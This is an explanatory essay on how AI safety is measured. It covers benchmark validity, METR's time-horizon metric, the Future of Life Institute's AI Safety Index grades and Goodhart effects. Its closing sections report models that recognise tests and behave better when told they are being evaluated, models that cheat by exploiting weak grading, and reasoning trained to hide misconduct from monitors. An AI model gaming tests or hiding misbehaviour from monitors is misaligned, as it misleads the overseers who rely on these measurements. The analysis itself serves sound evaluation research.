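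Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem because they rely on terms such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 38.2% reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. Reused questions can produce misleading scores. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses convenient numbers, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles larger numbers. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

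Only 8.1% of the benchmarks in the review were about alignment, so these percentages mainly describe how the field measures ability. The review leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, which are often the ones they cite when they release a model. It also gives obscure and famous benchmarks equal weight. When two people coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what guessing would produce. The exact percentages could therefore change if other experts repeated the work, though probably not enough to make 16.0% acceptable.

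Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Of these, 170 (81%) test only for known risks with prepared triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Two revealed risks that nobody had anticipated. Some imbalance is unavoidable, because the designers of a fixed test must be able to describe what they are looking for. The imbalance does harm when readers take a pass to mean that a model is safe, and only 34% of the benchmarks specify which risks they leave out.

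The second fault they found is that most of the benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, which don't measure how severe a failure is. An insult and a workable recipe for a nerve agent would each count as one failure on a pass or fail benchmark that covers both. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish between levels of harm, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

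Yu and colleagues also show that high refusal rates can hide differences in exposure. They estimate exposure by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 95.1% of prompts for hateful or toxic content, but hateful requests were nearly three times as common. The estimated exposure was about 11 unrefused requests per million queries for self-harm and about 69 per million for hate. The calculation assumes that people phrase their requests much as the benchmark does. It also leaves out severity, which could easily make self-harm the more serious problem.

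Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the "good" standard 12.5% of the time. The researchers nevertheless estimate that the potential harm from Sol is about 14 times as great, mostly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A health minister deciding which company to call in first should use this estimate, but a parent choosing between the two chatbots should ignore it.

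### How METR builds its time horizon

Many of these faults come from haste or lack of money, so it helps to look at a metric that a well-resourced team built carefully. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete and calls this the model's time horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost the chart of these estimates, often as evidence that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. A Google DeepMind engineer described the chart as "many people's first introduction" to the case for taking AI seriously.

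The time horizon is a measure of capability. It matters for safety because many developers have committed to using capability measurements to decide which safeguards a model needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the original method:

1. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest took people a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. In a nine-minute task, the person had to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour one, they had to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster.
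2. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, for a total of 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that gives less weight to very slow ones. For 21 tasks they had no human times and used researchers' estimates.
3. They had each AI model attempt each task about eight times and marked every attempt as a success or a failure.
4. For each model, they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any length.
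5. They read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. That length is the model's 50% time horizon.

The curve has the formula

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into exactly one half. When a task is as long as the horizon, t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model has a 50% chance.

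The same formula gives the horizon at other success rates, since it implies that the odds of success are h/t raised to the power β. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so if β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Most of the models Kwa and colleagues tested had flatter curves, and their 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. OpenAI's o3, the best of them, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and dividing by five gives an 80% horizon of about 22 minutes.

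Extending the same curve gives time horizons of about four minutes at a 95% success rate and half a minute at 99%. METR does not publish a 99% figure because, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the answer. A company that wants to leave a model unsupervised needs to know its time horizons at these high success rates, where the measurements are weakest.

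### The November 2026 update

In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present new evidence on how far public models could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks far longer than the original ones and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. The same article puts the doubling time on the earlier chart at four months. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, though they thought growth might have sped up since 2024. If the old ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons still holds, a model that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of between about two hours 40 minutes and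 four hours.

The rate of growth is better established than the length of any one model's horizon. The original study estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Individual horizon estimates had wide error bars, but the errors tended to shift them all in the same direction. If the sample happens to include unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the growth rate barely changes.

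*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on November 29, supports the same conclusion. It added the uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's speed and another's would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from roughly 7 to 37 hours. ErnestScribbler adds that the doubling time could be biased if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which only METR has the data to check.

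Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that the doublings on the chart are not all equal steps, though readers will assume they are. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needed to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty was close to a straight line, so this flaw in the unit affects the history of the trend more than comparisons between today's leading models.

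METR's horizons are getting harder to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. In May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it then had. Fitting the logistic curve requires failures as well as successes, so when a model completes nearly every task, the 50% point lies beyond the data and the fitted curve is mostly a guess.

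Longer tasks are expensive, too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist time and probably cost over a million dollars. If horizons double every four months, a model with a 32-hour horizon would follow one with a 16-hour horizon only four months later.

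Longer work also tends to be harder to mark. According to Newsroom America, the November update included tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### What a decision-maker can learn from a time horizon

The number describes how hard the tasks are, though many people misread it as the length of time an AI can work on its own. An AI that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The human times also come from people who are new to the task. When Kwa and colleagues timed different groups on real fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the models' success matched what the contractors' times predicted. At those ratios, 16 hours of a contractor's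 work might take someone who knows the code between about 50 minutes and a little over three hours.

The tasks are also narrow. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that all the original tasks involved software or research, and METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that horizons on real work at those companies are far shorter than the chart implies. By Naam's estimate, leading models in September should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's own data put it at about 12 minutes. Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from a separate index of general capability, and METR never measured it, which weakens the comparison. Shorter horizons on real work are still plausible, since METR found that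 models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

The horizon's biggest limit as a measure of risk is that it covers only what a model can do. Even if no model recognised tests and behaved differently in them, the horizon would not show whether a model would misuse its abilities or how well its safeguards work. Someone who wanted to include it in a company's safety grade would first have to decide whether a high number was good or bad.

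The success rate that matters depends on the harm. A hospital that lets a model edit drug records needs something close to 99%. A criminal who loses nothing by failing can keep trying, but repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Persistence would get the criminal through about two-thirds of them, whereas four independent attempts with even odds would succeed at least once 94% of the time. A model can also be dangerous on tasks longer than its 50% horizon, since o3's curve gives a 20% chance of success on a task of about nine hours.

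The horizon is most useful for planning because its trend is its most reliable part. If horizons double every four months, a law that takes two years to pass will come into force after six more doublings, when the leading models can complete software tasks 64 times as long. Starting from 16 hours, that is about six months of human work. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the starting figure would move the date when models reach that level by nearly five months in either direction, so a legislature would reach much the same conclusion about whether the law would come in time.

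## How averaging many judgments into one grade loses information

A time horizon measures one ability, but a grade for a whole company has to combine things as different as its tests for bioweapons knowledge, its treatment of whistleblowers and its plans for controlling AI that outperforms people. One prominent attempt is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes about twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition, released in July, graded nine AI companies and gave its highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic.

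### How 37 indicators become one letter

The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 on 37 indicators, using company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. One indicator is how a company's leading model does on a Stanford safety benchmark, and another is whether employees can safely report concerns. The indicators fall into six domains, with between four and ten in each. A panel of seven outside experts, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies:

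1. Each reviewer read the evidence for the domains closest to their expertise and gave each company one letter per domain. Not every reviewer graded every domain.
2. Reviewers decided for themselves how much each indicator should count, because the institute set no fixed weights within a domain.
3. The institute turned the letters into numbers (A is 4.0, B is 3.0, C is 2.0, D is 1.0 and F is 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts 0.3). It averaged the reviewers' numbers to get a score for each domain.
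4. It averaged the six domain scores and turned the result back into a letter.

The institute publishes the domain letters, the overall scores and some of the reviewers' comments, but keeps their individual grades confidential.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
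| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

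Averaging the reviewers' grades hides how far they disagreed. If one reviewer gives a company a B and another gives it an F, the domain score is 1.5, the same as if they had nearly agreed and given it a C- and a D+. Confidentiality may help reviewers to be frank, but the institute could publish the spread of grades without naming the reviewers.

Reviewers' freedom to choose weights makes the grades less consistent. The summer edition added an indicator for military use of AI, and the institute reports that reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic, although several other companies were pursuing defence work. The institute acknowledges that expert discretion is in tension with consistency.

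Averaging makes a grade depend less on any one person. If the seven reviewers' errors were independent, their average would typically be off by a little more than a third as much as a single reviewer's grade. But averaging can't remove a lean the reviewers share. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates with significant concerns about advanced AI. Such a shared lean would probably lower the companies' grades more than it changed their ranking, so it matters more to a minister asking whether any company is safe enough than to one choosing between two suppliers.

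### What the rounding hides

The institute appears to round its letters down. Anthropic's six domain letters average 2.55, but its overall score is 2.66, and the other eight companies' letters also average less than their scores. The overall letters also fit this pattern. A B- starts at 2.7, so Anthropic's 2.66 becomes a C+.

Rounding to the nearest letter would have given Anthropic a B- and raised xAI and DeepSeek from F to D-. It would also have eliminated two of the edition's most quotable findings, that no company scored above C+ and that one company each from the United States, China and Europe failed. Rounding down is a reasonable convention, but someone who sees only the letters can't tell how much the findings depend on it.

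Rounding also distorts trends. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). By summer its score had fallen to 2.28, which lowered its grade in the table from C+ to C, though the text of the summer report still gives it a C+. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C.

The domain letters and the overall scores can rank companies differently. The Chinese developer Z.ai scores 0.88 overall and Alibaba Cloud, also Chinese, scores 0.87, yet Alibaba's letter is the same in five domains and higher in the sixth, governance. This can happen without an arithmetic mistake because an F covers every score from 0 up to 0.7, so Z.ai could have scored higher in other domains without getting a better letter.

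Z.ai's 0.01 lead over Alibaba is too small to be meaningful, and the two companies should be reported as tied. Suppose all seven reviewers graded governance. If one of them had given Alibaba a D- instead of an F, its governance score would have risen by 0.7 ÷ 7 = 0.1 and its overall score by about 0.017, enough to put it ahead of Z.ai. The effect would be larger if fewer reviewers graded the domain.

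### Whether a strength can make up for a weakness

An average can stay almost the same when the grades it combines change. Between the winter and summer editions, Anthropic's overall score went from 2.67 to 2.66, although all six of its domain grades changed. Risk assessment fell from B to C+ and information sharing fell from A- to B+, while the other four rose.

The changes cancelled out because an average is a compensatory rule, in which strength in one area offsets weakness in another. Anthropic's C+ includes a D+ for existential safety, the domain that covers plans and research for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Its B for governance and B+ for information sharing offset the D+. Under a non-compensatory rule, a company must meet a minimum in each area, however strong it is in the others. In a driving test, for example, a candidate who runs a red light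 fails even if they park well.

The simplest non-compensatory rule grades each company by its weakest domain. Anthropic and OpenAI then tie at D+, Google DeepMind gets a D and the other six all get an F. For these companies, the rule discards more information than averaging does. No company has a lower grade in any other domain than in existential safety, so the rule ranks them on the four indicators in that domain and ignores the other 33. Meta gets the same grade as Mistral, although Meta's overall score is four times as high.

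Another option is to require a minimum grade in every domain, but someone has to choose that minimum. If it is a C, nobody passes, and if it is a D, the top three do.

Letting a high score offset a low one makes sense when the two practices do much the same job. Thorough outside testing can make up for a small bug bounty programme, since both find flaws. The case is weaker for information sharing and existential safety. If a company can't control its system, publishing honest reports about it gives others a chance to intervene, which has some value but doesn't make up for the lack of control.

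People who accept an average still have to choose the weights. The institute counts every domain equally. Suppose a consumer protection agency instead counted current harms, which covers safety benchmarks and documented incidents, as half the total and each other domain as a tenth. If each letter counts at its listed value, Alibaba would score 1.09, Z.ai 1.02 and Meta 0.91. Meta would drop from fourth place to sixth, and the rounding in the letter grades is too small to change that. Reviewers had marked Meta down on current harms partly over children's safety, including a jury finding of $375 million.

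The agency can't determine the right weights from the evidence, because they depend on how much it cares about present harms compared with a possible loss of control, and on how likely it thinks a loss of control is. But almost any weights would keep the top three companies in the same order. Anthropic scored highest in every domain except risk assessment, where OpenAI was narrowly ahead, and OpenAI's letter grades are at least as high as Google DeepMind's in every domain.

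Some raters openly state how they weight different judgments. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index for individual models that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones. It gives refusals more weight because of the severity of the harms involved. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while another refuses 85% and answers 95%. With equal weights, the first model scores 82.5 and the second 90. If refusals count for three quarters of the score, the first scores 88.75 and the second 87.5. A company that runs a public chatbot might well prefer the first model, while a toxicology laboratory might well prefer the second.

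### No evidence and bad evidence

DeepSeek got an F for risk assessment. The Future of Life Institute found nothing from the company about testing its V4 model for dangerous biological or cyber abilities. DeepSeek may have run no tests, or it may have run thorough ones and kept the results private, and the grade would be the same in either case. The institute concedes that because companies control what they disclose, it is hard to tell "poor transparency" from "poor strategy and implementation".

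Reviewers disagreed about how to treat a lack of information. In governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies got an F. Alibaba got a D-, although reviewers cited documented retaliation against an employee who had reported a sexual assault. They also complained that Alibaba's record did not match its policy, so they had presumably given it some credit for the policy. As a result, a company with a documented case of retaliation outranked three with no reported cases. One would expect this from Power's work on auditing, since reviewers can assess a written policy much more easily than what happens in a workplace.

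Treating silence as failure is a sensible way to put pressure on companies, because if reviewers ignored missing evidence, a company could raise its grade by publishing less. But the rule also makes an F a poor estimate of danger. From an F alone, a regulator can't tell whether a company is secretive and needs an order to produce documents, or careless and needs to change how it works.

The institute lists other limits that could raise or lower grades. It can't verify what companies report and has to assume official reports are truthful, which favours companies that exaggerate. It can't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. It also warns that by focusing on documents it may undervalue safety culture, and that its "current harms" domain probably understates the real harm.

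Companies also differ in ways that a common scale captures poorly. Chinese developers tend to follow government standards, while American ones publish voluntary commitments, so the institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese rules along with the evidence. Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. That is a fair point about some safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, which an open developer can write as easily as a closed one.

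### The case for simple addition

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, is the classic defence of crude averages. It compares experts' overall judgements with simple formulas. In one case, a university committee had rated applicants to a graduate programme, and faculty members later rated how well the students had done. The committee's ratings correlated at only 0.19 with the later ones. A formula that gave equal weight to test scores, undergraduate grades and the quality of the applicant's college correlated at 0.48 with them.

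Dawes's explanation was that people are good at choosing which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them in their heads. Once they have chosen the facts, the exact weight given to each one matters much less, especially if the facts tend to be correlated.

Dawes's results support the institute's decision to count the six domains equally. Scores in the domains mostly rise and fall together, which is why the weights barely affect the top three. But Dawes's results also suggest that the institute would do better to change the step before, in which each reviewer turns as many as ten indicators into a single impression, and have reviewers score each indicator separately and then add up the scores.

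Dawes could show that the formula beat the committee because he could check both against later faculty ratings. Nobody has comparable outcome data for AI companies, and everyone hopes there will never be any for catastrophes. Comparing companies' early grades with their later incidents would provide only weak evidence, because there are just nine companies and those with the most users would tend to have the most incidents whatever their practices. So nobody knows whether the index predicts safety better than one well-informed expert would.

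Dawes also defended formulas for decisions with no outcome to check. One example was a dispute in Denver over which bullets the police should use. Policymakers and residents said how much stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders should matter, ballistics experts rated each bullet on those points, and a formula combined the weights and ratings. Everyone could see where value judgments had entered the calculation, even though nobody could prove the answer correct. The index is open in this way only at the level of its six domains, because the weights that reviewers used within each domain are private.

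### What the press kept and dropped

News coverage simplified the grades further. The most careful article, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), gave the top three scores to two decimals and explained that the grades were averaged expert assessments, not the results of an audit or a certification of any model. Axios left out the decimals but kept the main letter grades and described the method.

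*Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, an Agence France-Presse story run by the South African broadcaster eNCA, kept the companies' ranks and Anthropic's letter grade. But it placed DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, the reverse of the published order. It also described all nine companies as failing on existential threats, although only six received an F in that domain.

Fortune's headline on the winter edition went further, calling the whole index "an existential safety index" after one of its six domains (Kulp 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, called Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world" because it ranked first, though it did so with a C+ among only nine companies. But Krishan also led with the reported link between Anthropic's technology and a strike on a girls' school in Iran, which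 the C+ does not show.

### Whether the pressure works

The Future of Life Institute writes in its two-page summary that competition between companies may reward profit over safety, and that it hopes to counter this by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". A single letter grade suits that purpose better than a list of 37 findings because people will repeat the grade.

Some evidence suggests that companies responded to the index. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's press release for the winter edition, called five companies' answers to its survey a win for transparency. Five answered in summer too, but Meta had joined and xAI had dropped out. The winter edition had advised Meta to complete the survey as one of several ways to raise its score with "relatively modest effort". Max Tegmark, who leads the institute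 and has an obvious interest in the matter, told Axios that the index was already affecting discussions inside companies.

Whistleblowing policies are a clearer case. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), only OpenAI had published its full policy, and it did so after news reports about clauses that restricted criticism of the company. *Call on AI companies*, a campaigners' appeal, cited the index and urged the other companies to publish theirs. By December Anthropic had promised to publish its policy, and by the following summer it had. The index probably helped, but the campaign and California's new protections for whistleblowers may have helped too.

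Of the eight companies in both the winter and summer editions, seven had lower overall scores in summer and only Meta scored higher. The two indicators that the institute added and changes to the panel may explain part of the fall. But reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause development. A company can easily answer a survey or publish a policy, but it could lose its lead if it keeps a promise to pause.

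## How targets change what is measured: Goodhart effects

People publish safety grades to put pressure on companies, and that pressure can change what a grade means. If a company can raise its grade by publishing a policy it doesn't follow, the grade becomes a worse guide to its safety. Two scholars described this problem in the 1970s, in work that wasn't about AI.

At a conference in Sydney in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, joked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when someone uses it for control. Central banks had noticed that growth in certain measures of the money supply went along with growth in spending and prices, so they had set targets for those measures. In an account that a blog on central banking reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that the relationships might have weakened anyway after the 1973 oil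 shock, but that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures chosen as targets.

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a paper on how to tell whether social programmes work, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it is supposed to monitor. He had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in 1974, a year before Goodhart's joke.

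Goodhart's claim is that a relationship can break down because people respond to a new policy, even if no one cheats. Campbell's claim is about people with a reason to make a number look good. Both claims are hedged. Goodhart wrote only that regularities "tend to" collapse, and Campbell described a pressure that grows as a measure is used more. Strathern's better-known sentence, that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target, has no such hedge.

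*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It describes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Luck in the winning score

Suppose an agency tests many AI models and picks the one with the best safety score. Each score is the model's true safety plus noise, such as luck in which questions came up. A very high score usually comes from a safe model that also had good luck, so the winner's true safety is probably lower than its score. This is the regressional effect, in which selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that it affects every inexact measure.

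If true safety and noise are independent and both follow a bell curve, the size of the effect is easy to calculate:

expected true value = mean + [var(true) / (var(true) + var(noise))] × (score − mean)

Here "var" is the variance, which measures how spread out the values are and equals the square of the standard deviation. The fraction in square brackets is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models.

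Suppose the models' true safety averages 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, a variance of 100. On a short test whose noise also has a standard deviation of 10, true safety accounts for 100/200, or half, of the variance in scores. A model that scores 90 is 20 points above the mean, so its expected true safety is 70 + 0.5 × 20 = 80. On a longer test whose noise has a standard deviation of 5, the fraction rises to 100/125, or 0.8, and the expected true safety of a model that scores 90 is 86.

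If every model takes the same test, this correction pulls all the scores towards the mean but leaves their order unchanged. The agency still picks the right model but overestimates its true value. This matters if the agency requires a true value of at least 85, because a model that scores 90 on the short test is probably below that. The order can also change when models take different tests. A model that scores 88 on the long test has an expected true value of 84.4, which is higher than the 80 expected from a score of 90 on the short test.

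A developer can benefit more from luck by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best result. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. The score measures what people like, not safety, but picking the best of many results would inflate a safety score in the same way. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test several private versions of a model at once and publish only the score of the version they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

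To find out what luck alone could do, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error, which is the typical size of the luck in a score, is about 11 points. The best of several equally good versions should then beat their true score by these amounts:

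| Versions tested | Expected inflation, in standard errors | Expected inflation, in Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |

A company with 27 equally good versions of a model could expect to gain about 22 points from luck, which is more than the gap that contained four other models.

Meta's versions probably differed in quality, so some of its gain would have been real. If their true scores also had a standard deviation of 11 points, the best of 27 would score about 31 points above the average version, and by the regression formula half of that would be a real difference. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but they report about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another, so the experiment with identical copies is better evidence. Several of the researchers work at Cohere,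 which competes on the leaderboard and had questioned how the site treated its models. They disclose this, and readers don't have to rely on their good faith alone, since any company with access to private testing could repeat the experiment.

Choosing the version of a model with the best safety score can make the model look safer than it is. Suppose a developer has ten candidate versions, and each fails to refuse 5% of harmful requests. On a test of 400 requests, a typical version will fail about 20 times, but the luckiest of the ten will probably fail only 13 or 14 times. If the developer releases that version and publishes its score, the failure rate will look about a third lower than it really is.

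Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once. It would be easier for a regulator to retest the chosen version with new questions. This removes the effect of luck in the first set of questions, but a real advantage should still show up.

### When an old relationship stops holding

Longer tests reduce the regressional Goodhart effect but do little about the extremal effect, which occurs when selection pushes a proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. The relationship may always have been an approximation that worked well enough for ordinary values, or it may change beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

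Refusal rates could easily behave like this. Among models that refuse between 60% and 95% of dangerous medical requests, a higher rate probably means a safer model. But a developer who pushes the rate to 99.9% may end up with a model that won't tell a parent how much paracetamol is too much for a toddler. Counts of misconduct flags may mislead when they are very low. Among models that misbehave clumsily, fewer flags mean less misconduct, but a model with no flags may be well behaved or may be misbehaving in ways the monitor can't detect, and data on the clumsy models would not show which.

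A causal Goodhart effect occurs when someone acts on a proxy and the action breaks its link with the goal. Often the proxy and the goal were correlated only because something else caused both. For example, companies with detailed safety frameworks may tend to be safer because a large and influential safety team both writes the framework and makes the company safer. If a government makes detailed frameworks compulsory, companies without such a team will write them too, and a detailed framework will no longer be much evidence that a company is safe. The law might still do some good by making companies think about risks they had ignored, but officials would need another way to find out whether it had.

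In the crudest causal case, someone changes the measurement directly, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything. A developer would risk doing this if it trained a model to stop mentioning misconduct in its written reasoning. A monitor that reads the reasoning would then raise fewer flags, even if the model misbehaved as often as before.

### Developers who tune and models that notice

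The adversarial effect occurs when someone responds to a measure but has different goals from the person who set it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. With AI, both the developer and the model can game a measure in this way.

A developer can tune a model to a test by training it on similar material. To measure how much this could help on the Arena, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from the Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test built from Arena questions from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. A developer could do the same with a safety benchmark by training its model to refuse the benchmark's published harmful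 prompts. Most of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed rely on prepared prompts of this kind, so the risk is widespread. Testers can reduce it by keeping their questions secret and replacing them often.

Keeping test questions secret doesn't help when a model recognises that it is being tested, because a new question can still look like a test question. If some versions of a model behave better when they detect signs of a test, a developer that releases the version with the fewest misconduct flags will tend to choose one of them, even without intending to, for the same reason that it will tend to choose a version that got few flags by luck.

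Test recognition is now common and not limited to Astra. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported that Chinese models went in a few months from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

How models use this knowledge is less clear. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, contrary to the worry that models behave better in tests than in real use and so get scores that are too flattering.

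Hsu and Arnesen attribute these gaps to the models often misjudging what a test was for. A model that meets a warning halfway through a task might take it as a test of persistence and carry on. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective. Telling a model that it was in a test did not significantly change its performance. Telling it what the test was measuring improved its performance substantially, and giving it a false objective made its performance substantially worse.

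A score that is too low can also mislead a decision-maker. An official might hold back a model that behaves well in use, or a developer might spend months correcting a fault that appears only in tests. The finding also depends on how well Hsu and Arnesen matched the test situations to real ones, which is hard to do. They also work for the company that built the models.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more worrying result from a small experiment on Anthropic's models, which used a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Adding a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous model, Fable 5.1, the same sentence reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%.

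These results may be more consistent than they seem. The added sentence told Fable both that it was in a test and roughly what the test measured, and in OpenAI's study, knowledge of the objective made the difference. But peralice did the work in a couple of days, chose the change most likely to show an effect, and calls the findings very tentative.

Other results in the same post show how recognition could distort a comparison between models. On a benchmark full of planted opportunities to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5, about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression was that it exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does. A buyer who saw only the benchmark would think Fable 5.2 cheats about a third as often as Opus 5.5.

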